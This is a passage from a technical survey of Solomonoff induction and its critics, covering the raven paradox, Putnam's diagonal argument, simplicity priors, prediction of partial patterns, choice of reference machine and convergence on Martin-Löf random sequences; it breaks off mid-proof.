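The French philosopher Jean Nicod held that seeing an F that is a G supports the law that all Fs are Gs. By this criterion, a black raven supports "all ravens are black". Carl Hempel noticed that a green apple then supports this law too, because the law is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", which the apple supports by the same criterion.

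Many Bayesians accept that a non-black apple supports "all ravens are black", but add that the support is tiny because non-black things vastly outnumber ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter took this view in 2011 and hoped that Solomonoff's theory would give the right relative amounts of support for apples and ravens, though nobody had proved that it would. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that the universal prior violates Nicod's criterion, which says that observing a black raven supports the hypothesis, and they rejected the criterion.

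They begin with a prior that puts nearly all its weight on three sequences of observations:

- non-black things that are not ravens, forever (weight 1/2);
- black ravens, forever (weight 1/4);
- one black raven, then non-black ravens forever (weight just under 1/4).

The law holds in the first two sequences, so its probability starts at about 75 per cent. Suppose the first observation is a black raven. That eliminates the first sequence, which gave the law most of its probability, and leaves two sequences of nearly equal weight. The probability of the law falls to about 50 per cent. Mixing in a small amount of $M$ turns this toy prior into a universal prior for some reference machine.

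The general proof holds for every reference machine. It sorts the programs that fit the data so far into five groups and compares their total weights. $A$ is the weight of programs that obey the law but get the next observation wrong, and $B$ the weight of those that break the law and get it wrong. $C$ and $D$ are the weights of programs that get it right, $C$ for those that obey the law and $D$ for those that will eventually break it. $E$ belongs to the programs that fall silent, which count as obeying the law because they never print a non-black raven. A little algebra shows that confidence falls exactly when

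$$D\,(A+E) > B\,C$$

On any computable sequence that obeys the law, even an unbroken run of black ravens, this happens infinitely often under $M$ because of silent programs. A program that departs from the sequence at exactly step $t$ has to encode $t$, so $B$ is only about $2^{-K(t)}$. A program that falls silent at step $t$ can be much shorter, because it can follow the sequence "until the first number after $n$ that has no short description", which takes only a description of $n$. At such a step, $E$ is far larger than $B$. The next observation eliminates the silent programs, so their weight no longer counts toward the law.

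The normalised universal prior has no silent programs, so $E=0$. $A$ and $B$ are then similar in size, and $D$ tends to zero while $C$ does not. So from some step onwards $BC$ is larger, and every observation in the computable sequence raises confidence in the law.

Hempel concluded that a green apple supports the law that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter say that Solomonoff induction avoids this conclusion by violating Nicod's criterion. But on an endless computable sequence of green apples, each apple eventually adds support for the law under the normalised predictor. So although Nicod's criterion fails as a general rule, Hempel's conclusion still holds in the long run.

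To show that violating Nicod's criterion is not a flaw, Leike and Hutter borrow an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. That result is ten times as likely in the second world, so if the two worlds began with even odds, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50 per cent to about 9. The example is a convincing argument against Nicod's criterion as a universal rule. It does less to justify the infinitely many violations by $M$ on a sequence of only black ravens, because those come from programs that stop producing output and disappear when $M$ is normalised. The proof does not settle what happens with random data. If each observation is drawn independently from the three kinds the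 law permits, the competing quantities shrink at the same rate, and whether confidence in the law rises or falls depends on the reference machine and the particular observations drawn.

### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues against universal induction in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Universal Prediction*, and in the March 2026 chapter already cited. He starts from Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam required a universal method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. No method can do both, because for any computable predictor one can construct a computable sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of one half or less. The predictor incurs at least one bit of surprise at every step of this sequence, while a predictor that knows the construction incurs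 none.

Laplace's rule, the predictor derived from the uniform density over $\theta$, is a simple example of a predictor that this construction defeats. If the construction picks 0 whenever the rule gives both bits equal probability, the first bit is 0. The rule then gives 0 the higher probability, so the construction picks 1. That restores the tie, so it picks 0 again. The result is 010101..., a sequence with an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never predicts better than chance.

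The argument does not apply to uncomputable predictors, which can have strong guarantees. Sterkenburg distinguishes two kinds of universality. A predictor is universally reliable if it converges whenever the data are computable, which is an assumption about the world. Universal optimality need not involve such an assumption, since it only requires the predictor to do about as well as any available method. A mixture is optimal in this sense among the predictors it contains, because it dominates them. On any sequence, a predictor with weight 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits of surprise in total. Hutter had already used dominance to show that $M$ can predict well in uncomputable environments. For example, if a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, $M$ still predicts as well as Laplace's rule, apart from a constant.

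Dominance may be the theory's best reply to Hume. Hans Reichenbach hoped to show that induction succeeds if any method does, without having to show that it will succeed. Dominance gives almost exactly this result for the mixture of all computable predictors. But by Putnam's argument this mixture is not computable, so no one could use it.

Levin's enlargement of the class to lower semicomputable semimeasures seems to avoid the problem. It uses the same approach as the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that are defined for every input. Then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would also be computable and defined for every input, yet it would differ from every function on the list. If the class also includes functions that are undefined for some inputs, there is no contradiction, because $f_n(n)$ may be undefined. This larger class contains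 a universal member. Similarly, the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains $M$, which dominates every member of the class.

Although $M$ is lower semicomputable, the ratios $M(x1)/M(x)$ that a predictor uses are not. Sterkenburg credits this result to another 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter and gives a shorter proof. If a program could approximate the predicted probabilities from below, we could use it to build a sequence that starts with ones. A sequence that continues with ones forever is computable, so the predicted probability of another 1 must at some point exceed one half, and the program's rising estimate will eventually show this. We then add a 0 at that point, followed by more ones until the same thing happens, then another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor infinitely often gives the wrong bit a probability greater than one half. This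 contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence.

Admitting all limit-computable predictors would not help either, because Putnam's original argument can then be repeated with a machine that can solve the halting problem. According to Sterkenburg, the two arguments together rule out every further attempt to escape the problem by enlarging the class of predictors in this way.

Defenders generally answer that $M$ is an ideal. Solomonoff called it a gold standard, and Hutter agrees that practical methods have to compromise. Philosophers study other norms that no limited mind could meet, so uncomputability alone does not disqualify $M$. Sterkenburg objects that this ideal gives very little guidance. For any computable predictor, someone can choose a reference machine and limits on computing time that make the predictor an approximation to $M$. Once computability is no longer required,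 he also sees little reason to accept semimeasures. The plain mixture over computable distributions, which Solomonoff himself described in 1964, is just as reliable, and its probabilities sum to one.

### Does simplicity do any work?

Solomonoff's theory is often used to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter derive a preference for short programs from the assumption that all programs of a given length are equally likely, which looks like pure indifference. The preference follows because a shorter program can be padded to the full length in more ways.

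Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity does anything. The proof that $M$ converges uses only dominance, which any positive weights over the same class provide. Predictions would also converge under a prior that reversed the order of the first million hypotheses, putting the simplest last among them.

The link with program length is also weaker than the formula for $M$ suggests. If the coin behind that formula lands 1 nine times out of ten instead of being fair, a program of ten ones has probability 0.35 and a program of two zeros has 0.01, so the longer program is much more likely. Wood and colleagues, and later Sterkenburg, showed that such changes to the coin do not alter the class of universal priors generated as the reference machine varies. The same prior can therefore look like a preference for short programs under one description and not under another.

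Defenders can answer that the weights determine how fast a predictor learns, even if they do not determine whether it learns. The error bound is proportional to the logarithm of the inverse weight of the true hypothesis, and Hutter showed that no computable prior with a short description can improve on the bound given by the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ by more than a constant. Any prior must also favour some hypotheses over others, because infinitely many hypotheses share a finite total weight, so all but finitely many must have very small weights.

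Both points are correct, but neither justifies Occam's razor as people normally use it. Hutter's result holds on every reference machine, but machines differ in what counts as short, and the constant can be larger than any data set. He proved that a predictor loses little in the long run by favouring hypotheses that are simple on its own machine. We need a further premise to conclude that the world is simple, or that scientists should prefer theories that seem simple to them.

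### Neth's dilemma

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2023) concerns two objections that defenders usually answer separately. The first is that predictions depend on the reference machine. The standard reply is that the predictions of any two universal priors converge with probability one on data from a computable distribution. The second objection is that the prior is incomputable, and the standard reply is to use a computable approximation.

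As Sterkenburg reports the argument, the two answers are incompatible because convergence is a property of the uncomputable priors. Two computable approximations need not come to agree, even when the data are computable. For example, Laplace's rule and a predictor designed to detect alternating bits are both approximations in the loose sense available. On 010101..., Laplace's rule keeps giving probabilities near one half, while the other predictor comes to give the correct next bit a probability near one. So a defender who replaces the uncomputable prior with an approximation to get a usable method can no longer say that the starting point stops mattering.

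Convergence is also weaker than it sounds when the data are finite. Any two given machines will agree in their predictions after enough data. But every actual forecast is made from data that are already fixed, and for any such data someone can choose two machines that disagree about the next bit as much as they like.

Hutter had proposed a remedy for this part of the problem in 2007, which was to put all existing scientific knowledge, $y$, before a short sequence $x$ and predict the continuation of $yx$. Because the combined string is long, the predictions of reasonable machines should differ less. This is a fair description of how people forecast, and it probably removes most of the arbitrariness among machines that were not designed to skew the predictions. However, the remedy depends on which machines count as reasonable, and it does not solve the other half of the dilemma, because the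 predictor is still uncomputable.

### The no-free-lunch objection

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in their no-free-lunch theorems that every learning algorithm performs equally well on average when all possible data sets are weighted equally. Taken at face value, the theorems rule out a universal learner.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the equal weighting is absurd as a description of the world, because it makes the next raven equally likely to be any colour however many black ones have come before. The mathematics supports them. Equal weight on all sequences is the urn prior under which 999 black balls give no information about the next one, so assuming it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Solomonoff's prior also starts from uniform random bits, but it passes them through a universal machine, and the output has far more structure than the input.

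Machine learning researchers also use the slogan to mean that every learner needs assumptions that suit some situations and not others, a claim that does not involve averages. Sterkenburg defends this version. Putnam's construction proves it for computable predictors, since each of them fails on some computable sequence that another would predict perfectly. The proof does not apply to $M$, which is uncomputable, but the reliability of $M$ still rests on the assumption that the data are computable. Hutter considers this assumption very weak, because a physical system that violated it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the view that Turing machines can carry out any mechanical procedure. Sterkenburg replies that the original thesis is about what people can calculate, and that the claim about physical systems is separate and hard to assess.

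Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that they need such an assumption. They say that learning works given a preference for simple theories and a general bias towards structured environments, and that every scientist relies on both. They also recognise that machine learning usually assumes that a rule which fits enough examples will fit new ones, and that this is close to the uniformity of nature that Hume said people assume without justification. On the Bayesian view that Sterkenburg takes as his background, the rules of probability govern how to move from a prior to a conclusion, but no argument can establish the prior from nothing. Solomonoff's prior makes a much broader assumption than most, but Hume's question still applies to it.

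## Can universal induction find a pattern in only part of the data?

Solomonoff's bound assumes that a computable distribution produces the whole sequence, but real data often have a pattern in only some places. Hutter posed a simple case in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may form an uncomputable sequence. The data might begin 00 11 11 00 11. A child would soon notice the copying and get every second bit right, but in 2009 Hutter did not know whether Solomonoff's method would.

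If coin flips chose the odd bits, the bound would apply, because "flip a coin, then copy the result" is a computable distribution. But the bound is an average over the data that such a distribution would produce. It allows failure on exceptional sequences that have probability zero in total, and a sequence with arbitrary odd bits may be one of them. (Whether convergence holds on every individually random sequence is a separate problem.)

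Because $M$ dominates the flip-and-copy hypothesis, which assigns probability $2^{-n}$ to any $2n$ bits that obey the pattern, $M$'s total surprise on those bits is at most $n$ bits plus a constant. The bound doesn't limit how that surprise is divided between the odd bits and the copies. If $M$ predicts the odd bits better than chance, and its surprise on them is 1,000 bits less than $n$, the bound permits about 1,000 more bits of surprise on the copies.

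### The normalised prior learns the pattern

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane solved this problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), and they report that it had resisted experts for six years. They represent a partial pattern by a computable function $f$ that reads the data so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. In Hutter's example, $f$ predicts that each bit at an even position will equal the bit before it, and abstains at odd positions. Suppose that $f$ predicts infinitely often and is never wrong on the actual sequence, whose other bits can be anything. Then, at the steps where $f$ predicts, the probability that the normalised universal prior $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives to the correct bit tends to 1.

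The proof goes as follows.

1. Run every program on the reference machine. When a program's output first contradicts $f$, cut the output just after the wrong bit and record the program with its shortened output. Ignore programs that never contradict $f$.
2. If one recorded program is the beginning of another, the two have the same shortened output, because the longer program can only add to what the shorter one prints. Keep the shorter program. Now no program on the list is the beginning of another, so their weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ sum to at most one.
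3. Each program on the list counts towards exactly one string. This allows a comparison with a different universal prior, $m(x)$, the chance that a machine fed random bits prints exactly $x$ and halts, which equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor. Wherever $f$ predicts, the weight that $M$ gives to the data followed by the wrong bit is at most a constant times the weight that $m$ gives to the same string.
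4. Flipping the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so $m$ gives similar weights to the wrong and the right continuation.

Writing $\bar x_t$ for the wrong bit at step $t$, the result is

$$M_{\text{norm}}(\bar x_t\mid x_{<t})\ \le\ c\,\frac{m(x_{1:t})}{M(x_{1:t})}$$

The right-hand side compares the programs that print the correct string and halt with all the programs whose output begins with that string. On a string of $n$ ones, $M$ stays above a fixed constant while $m$ is about $2^{-K(n)}$, so the ratio tends to zero. Andreev and Kumok (2014) note in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes…* that the ratio stays above a positive constant on strings of $n$ zeros followed by a one. But the proof only needs the ratio to tend to zero along every infinite sequence, and no infinite sequence begins with more than one string of that form. To show that the ratio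 does tend to zero along every infinite sequence, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky.

The first step also requires $f$ to halt, since otherwise there would be no way to tell where a program first contradicts it. Lattimore and colleagues showed that $f$ only has to halt on the beginnings of the actual sequence. Suppose the data consist of programs that each print something, each followed by the first bit of its output. A rule that runs each program predicts those bits correctly, although it would run forever on a program that printed nothing. $M_{\text{norm}}$ learns this rule too. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever, such as one that waits for a program to halt and then predicts a 1. They also left open the case of noisy patterns, such as one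 in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it 90 per cent of the time.

### The unnormalised prior can fail

Lattimore and colleagues also constructed a sequence that obeys the copying rule but on which $M$, without normalisation, infinitely often gives the correct copy a probability that is below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

The construction builds a short string $z$ to which $M$ assigns little probability of continuing. For a fixed number $n$, it computes increasing approximations to $M$, and whenever the weight of $z$ followed by some bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, it appends the opposite bit to $z$. Each step excludes a continuation with weight above $2^{-n}$, so the process stops within $2^n$ steps, and by then neither continuation of $z$ has weight above $2^{-n}$. But $z$ has weight of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, because a program of about $K(n)$ bits can carry out the process,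 printing $z$ and then running forever without printing more. For $n=20$, with $K(n)$ at about 9 bits and ignoring constants, $M$ gives a probability of only about one in a thousand that another bit follows $z$.

Joining many such strings and doubling every bit gives the required sequence, because a program that stops producing output on the original becomes one that stops just before a copy. The four-step proof also applies to $M$ and shows that the wrong bit's probability still tends to zero, while the correct bit's probability stays above some positive constant. So with either version, a forecaster who always picks the likelier bit eventually makes no mistakes on the copies.

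Lattimore and colleagues were surprised that normalisation mattered, because the earlier convergence results did not depend on it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that, under Solomonoff's theorem, $M_{\text{norm}}$ predicts just as well as $M$. Solomonoff preferred the normalised version because its error bound has a smaller constant. He explains in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) that his way of normalising raises the probabilities of strings as far as possible above those of $M$, which shrinks the bound accordingly.

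### How quickly do the errors shrink?

Lattimore and colleagues hoped for a total error of at most a constant times $K(f)$, which would match Solomonoff's bound for whole sequences. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, published in October and revised in November, proved that no such bound exists. For some sequences of repeated bits, the errors of $M_{\text{norm}}$ on the copies have an infinite sum. For infinitely many $N$, the total over the first $N$ bits is at least a constant times

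$$\frac{\log N}{\log\log N}$$

This grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the expression is about 4.6 for a million bits and 7.5 for a million million.

They also proved an upper bound. Let $k$ be the length of a program that decides whether a string obeys the pattern. For any power $\gamma>1$, and summing only over the steps at which the pattern fixes the next bit,

$$\sum_{t} M_{\text{norm}}(\bar x_t\mid x_{<t})^{\gamma}\ \le\ O\big(k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}\big)$$

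Both results can hold together. For example, errors of $1/t$ have an infinite sum, but their squares sum to about 1.64. Whenever the sum of squares is finite, the errors must tend to zero. The same method shows that the sum of $(m/M)^\gamma$ is finite along every sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of the unpublished note, but this finite sum implies its result, so the 2011 theorem no longer depends on a private communication.

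This bound grows much faster with the pattern's complexity than Solomonoff's does. A 20-bit program for a whole sequence adds about 14 to Solomonoff's bound on the total error. For squared errors on a 20-bit partial pattern, the factor $2^{\gamma k}$ alone is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

### Weights against flow

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok devised to study the sum of $m/M$. Alice and Bob play on the infinite binary tree, in which each branch is a possible sequence. Alice has a total weight of one, which she gradually places on nodes and can never take back. Bob sends one unit of flow from the root and divides it at each node between the node's two children. He can hold some flow in reserve, but he cannot recall what he has sent. Alice wins if, along some branch, the sum of (weight/flow)$^\gamma$ exceeds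 an agreed limit $s$.

To connect the game with prediction, let Alice's weight at each node be the total weight of the programs that first break the pattern there, with each program's weight added when a computer discovers it. If Bob has a computable strategy that always wins, his flow is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so $M$ is everywhere at least a fixed fraction of it. That fraction is roughly $2^{-k}$, because computing the flow requires knowing the pattern. The errors of $M_{\text{norm}}$ are then at most about $2^k$ times the ratios in the game. This bound grows with a power of $2^k$, whereas Solomonoff's grows with $k$ because only the logarithm of such a fraction matters in his proof.

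If Alice had to place all her weight at the start, Bob could keep every sum at or below 1, even with $\gamma=1$, by dividing his flow in proportion to the weight further down. But Alice can wait for his reply before placing the rest. Suppose $\gamma=s=1$ and she puts 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00. To keep the sum of the two ratios at or below 1, Bob must send at least 1/2 through node 0.

- If he sends more than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for node 1. Alice puts her other 1/2 there, and the ratio exceeds 1.
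- If he sends exactly 1/2, all of it has to continue to node 00. At most 1/2 can then ever reach node 01, so Alice puts her other 1/2 there. With the contribution from node 0, the sum is at least 5/4.

Andreev and Kumok nested strategies of this kind inside one another to make the sum of $m/M$ arbitrarily large, which proved that it can be infinite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapted this construction to prove the lower bound on the errors.

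For $\gamma>1$ Bob can win. For every $i=1,2,3,\ldots$ he looks for a branch on which $i(i+1)2^i$ nodes have a ratio above $2^{-i}$, and sends just enough flow down it to bring one of those ratios back to $2^{-i}$. Each push lowers the ratios at all those nodes at once, which is why one unit of flow is enough. The ratios between $2^{-i}$ and $2^{1-i}$ on any branch then contribute at most

$$i(i+1)\,2^i\cdot\big(2^{1-i}\big)^{\gamma}$$

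When $\gamma=1$ this is $2i(i+1)$, and the sum over $i$ diverges. For any larger $\gamma$, the terms shrink geometrically. Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a limit $s$ of 268 for squares ($\gamma=2$), but about 57,000 for $\gamma=1.1$.

### A sunrise problem with extra information

Hutter recounts that Laplace, who believed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since the creation, used his rule to put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. As with the black ravens, if the sun keeps rising every day, the probability $M$ assigns to it always rising tends to 1.

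Bauwens and Kuznetsov put the sunrises in the even positions, writing 0 for each, and let the odd positions hold other information. Zeros in the even positions are a partial pattern, so the predicted chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow tends to zero. But for some choices of the odd bits these daily chances $e_n$ have an infinite sum, and then

$$\prod_{n\ge N}(1-e_n)\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\sum_{n\ge N}e_n\Big)=0$$

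Multiplying the daily forecasts together gives probability zero that the sun rises forever. Suppose the chance that the sun fails to rise on day $n$ is $1/n$. After a million days, tomorrow's risk is one in a million, but the chance that the sun rises on each of the next million days is 1/2, and the chance that it keeps rising through day one billion is 1/1000.

In one thought experiment, two people predict by algorithmic probability. One has the sunrise record and some random noise. The other also has a black box that produces new information every day, with no claimed connection to the world. The second person may become convinced that the sun will one day fail to rise, while never expecting that to happen the next day. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give reasons for caution. The black box's output would have to be uncomputable, and every computable distribution gives probability zero to the set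 of outputs with this effect. The product of the daily sunrise forecasts also includes forecasts that depend on information the box has yet to produce, so it is not an ordinary forecast made today. Someone who knows which bits are to be predicted can use a different prior that avoids the problem.

### Labelled and unordered data

Classification is the practical reason to care about partial patterns. A program learning to read handwriting guesses which character an image shows, then receives the correct answer. The rule from images to characters may be simple even if no simple or computable process produces the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. If we write the inputs and labels as one sequence, Solomonoff's bound includes the complexity of whatever process produces the films, which is far greater than that of the classifier.

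They improved their own bound for classifiers whose labels a $k$-bit program computes within a fixed computable time limit. The sum of the errors, each raised to the power $\gamma>1$, is then at most $O(k^{1+\gamma}\log^{2\gamma}k)$, which is polynomial in $k$. The time limit makes it possible to list all the candidate classifiers, since a default label can replace the output of any program that runs too long. The proof then uses an idea from the halving algorithm, which predicts whatever most of the remaining candidates predict. Whenever the true classifier disagrees with the majority, at least half the candidates are eliminated, so with fewer than $2^k$ candidates this happens fewer than $k$ times. Without the power $\gamma$, the sum of the errors can still be infinite, even for a classifier that labels everything 0.

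Solomonoff had already taken another route. In his "operator induction", the data are pairs of questions $Q_i$ and answers $A_i$, and the mixture contains only rules $O_j$ for getting from a question to an answer:

$$P(A_1,\ldots,A_n\mid Q_1,\ldots,Q_n)=\sum_j a_j\prod_{i=1}^{n}O_j(A_i\mid Q_i)$$

Here $a_j$ is about $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the rule's shortest description. The complexity of the questions does not matter, because every rule takes them as given. If the true rule takes $k$ bits to describe, the expected squared error, summed over every symbol of every answer, is below $k\ln 2$. For a 100-bit rule that is about 69, however many questions there are. Solomonoff considers a case where someone asks a system about algebra until it makes few errors, then switches to linguistics. A rule that covers both subjects has a longer description, so $k$ increases sharply and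 the bound allows a new run of errors.

Leaving out the questions gives a method for unordered data, such as a list of acceptable sentences from which to learn a grammar. Each hypothesis is then a probability distribution over single items. The probability of the collection under a hypothesis is the product of the items' probabilities, and the method takes a weighted average of these products over all hypotheses. The products don't depend on the order of the items, so the method cannot learn anything from the order.

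Online algorithmic probability, which Alexey Chernov and colleagues introduced in 2008, also takes the inputs as given but allows each label to depend on everything that came before. By definition, the probability of the record changes only when a label arrives. The probabilities of successive labels therefore multiply to the probability of the whole record, which for a $k$-bit classifier is at least a constant times $2^{-k}$. Taking logarithms bounds the total error by $k\ln2+O(1)$, as in Solomonoff's theorem, without normalising. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that on some sequences of inputs this total is finite while the total for $M$ is infinite.

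The disadvantage is that separate predictors can miss structure that a joint one finds. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (Bauwens and Marchenko, 2025) compares the length of the shortest program for a whole string with the combined length of two programs, one that prints each even bit given the odd bits so far and one that prints each odd bit given the even bits so far. An earlier theorem by Bauwens shows that for some strings of $n$ bits, the two programs together are longer than the single one by about $n\log_2\frac43 \approx 0.415n$ bits. Bauwens and Marchenko proved that with limited memory the gap shrinks to a logarithmic term, provided the two programs may use slightly more memory than the single one, so the large gap depends on complexity being uncomputable.

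### Irrelevant input to an agent

Hutter asked a similar question about AIXI when some of its observations are irrelevant, meaning that they affect no rewards and carry no information about future observations. If the irrelevant part comes from a computable distribution, Solomonoff's predictor still predicts well, and Hutter expected AIXI to do well too. He was less sure about irrelevant input that is complex or uncomputable. An example would be a screen of patternless images shown to an agent whose rewards follow a simple rule.

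AIXI's mixture is a form of online algorithmic probability in which only the agent's actions count as inputs. AIXI has to predict observations as well as rewards, because its plans average over what it might see next, so the online bound still depends on the complexity of the images. The theorem on partial patterns shows that if some rule computes each reward from the history and the latest image, a passive observer using the normalised prior will come to predict the rewards accurately, whatever the images are. This does not guarantee good actions, because planning also depends on forecasts of future images, which the theorem does not cover. Without normalisation, silent programs could also make an agent act as though its rewards were about to end, because the usual definition of value treats lost probability as zero reward. Hutter's approach to irrelevant input was a separate model that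 compresses the history with a feature map.

### Does normalising remove the bad predictions?

Hutter conjectured that the normalised prior would share $M$'s occasional bad predictions. For $M$, the probability of a wrong prediction at step $t$ is at least about $2^{-K(t)}$, which falls more slowly than any computable sequence with a finite sum.

For binary data, the same bound holds after normalising. Any program whose output begins with the correct bits $x_{1:t}$ can be given the prefix "flip bit $t$", which adds about $K(t)$ bits. The new program prints the same string with the last bit wrong, so the wrong continuation has at least about $2^{-K(t)}$ times the weight of the correct one. Normalising leaves this ratio unchanged, so the normalised prior must also give the wrong bit a probability of at least about $2^{-K(t)}$. These unavoidable errors are small in total because the numbers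 $2^{-K(t)}$ sum to at most one. The infinite sums of errors that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found on partial patterns are a more serious weakness, and they also occur with the normalised prior.

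## Is there a best choice of prior?

Almost every bound on $M$ includes a constant that depends on the reference machine. Suppose that machine $V$ can run any program written for machine $U$ once it has read a 100-bit translator. Then a string's complexity on $V$ is at most 100 bits higher than on $U$, and for every string $x$

$$M_V(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-100}\,M_U(x)$$

A factor of $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$, so the two priors can give very different forecasts at first.

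For a predictor, as with green and grue, a bad choice of machine adds at most the length of the translator in total surprise, here 100 bits, and Leike notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible machine. But an agent may never recover from a bad prior, because it may see the evidence that would correct the prior only by taking actions that look bad under it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed in the long run on every machine. Hutter thought that identifying the natural machines would answer one of the two most important criticisms of algorithmic information theory, the study of complexity and randomness through program length.

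### Averaging over all machines

Instead of picking one machine, we could average over all of them. To see what this achieves, recall that universal machines and Bayes mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures give the same set of priors. Wood and colleagues also showed that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others but are not in this set. For example, a dominant semimeasure can give probability 1/2 each to a first symbol of 0 and a first symbol of 1. No mixture can do this, because every mixture gives some weight to the hypothesis that no symbol ever appears.

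Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, published in August, studied the average over machines. Young gives each machine $U_i$ a weight $\mathcal H(U_i)$ and predicts with

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,M_{U_i}(x)$$

These averages form the same set of priors again. Every average is in the set because each $M_{U_i}$ is itself a mixture, and multiplying out the weights gives a single mixture over all the semimeasures. For the converse, let $\xi$ be any universal prior and $c$ any such average. Since $c$ is lower semicomputable, it is one of the components of $\xi$, so $\xi=(1-\delta)\,\xi'+\delta c$ for some small $\delta$. The remainder $\xi'$ is also a universal prior, so it already appears in the average $c$. Shifting weight in $c$ onto $\xi'$ therefore gives $\xi$, which makes $\xi$ an average too.

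Averaging over machines replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of weights, and unrestricted weights can reproduce any universal prior, good or bad. Young counts this as a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines, because any property that picks out better priors must also restrict the weights.

### Müller's random walk

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to derive the machines' weights from the machines themselves. A universal machine reads random bits one at a time. After each bit, it responds to the rest of its input as some machine, perhaps a different one, would from the start. For example, once $U$ has read the translator for $V$, it behaves exactly like $V$. This defines a random walk from machine to machine, and Müller looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that the walk leaves unchanged. A machine would then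 have a high weight if high-weight machines often turned into it, so a contrived machine that others rarely turn into would have a low weight.

No stationary distribution exists. Müller constructed an infinite chain of universal machines in which each machine very probably turns into the next. The small remaining probability leads back to a fixed reference machine, which keeps every machine in the chain universal. If the chances of turning back were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the walk would have about a 58 per cent chance of never turning back. Because the walk's probability keeps moving along such chains, the share of any particular machine tends to zero, and the method gives no weights at all.

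Hutter's more modest proposal is to list desirable properties. But long-run results rarely depend on the choice of machine, so few known properties would favour one machine over another. For some years, convergence on every random sequence looked like a possible exception.

### Convergence on every random sequence

Solomonoff's theorem allows $M$ to fail on exceptional sequences whose total probability is zero. Some of these failures are harmless. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, and it would be reasonable for $M$ to predict heads. The interesting question is whether $M$ can fail on a sequence that looks typical.

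Per Martin-Löf made "typical" precise in 1966. In an equivalent definition due to Levin, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable distribution $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that

$$M(x_{1:n})\ \le\ c\,\mu(x_{1:n})\quad\text{for all } n$$

In other words, no alternative in the mixture ever assigns the sequence more than a fixed multiple of the probability that $\mu$ assigns it. An endless run of heads fails this test when $\mu$ is a fair coin, because $M$ stays above a positive constant while $\mu$ halves at every step. Sequences that pass this test also pass every computable statistical test, such as a check for the right long-run frequencies.

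Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated in a standard textbook that $M$ converges on all these sequences. *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003) pointed out a gap in the proof. The proof relied on the ratio $M/\mu$ having a limit whenever it stays bounded, which nobody had shown. Hutter offered 128 euros for a solution.

Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, found a universal prior that fails. They began with a sequence $\alpha$ defined one bit at a time:

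$$\alpha_n=0\ \text{ if } M(\alpha_{<n}0)\le 2^{-n},\qquad \alpha_n=1\ \text{ otherwise}$$

This keeps $M(\alpha_{1:n})$ at or below $2^{-n}$, so $\alpha$ is random for a fair coin. Order all sequences alphabetically, and let $\nu$ give sequences before $\alpha$ their fair-coin probability and sequences after $\alpha$ probability zero. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, because better estimates of $M$ only move $\alpha$ later in the order. Wherever $\alpha$ has a 0 followed by a 1, replacing the 0 with a 1 would give a sequence after $\alpha$, so $\nu$ gives the 0 probability 1. A mixture of eight parts $\nu$ and one part $M$ is still universal, but it gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3 when the true probability is 1/2. The pattern 01 begins at about a quarter of the positions in $\alpha$, so these errors keep occurring.

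Since Hutter and Muchnik had built this prior to fail, another universal prior might still have succeeded. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for a fair coin, and published a journal version in 2015. A weaker version of their theorem has a short proof:

1. Given a mixture $M$, define $\alpha$ as before. Then define a copy of $M$ in which a 1 at step $n$ has probability zero unless $M$ gives the alternative, a 0 at that step, a total weight above $2^{-n}$.
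2. On $\alpha$ the copy always equals $M$, so the data never reduce its share of the mixture.
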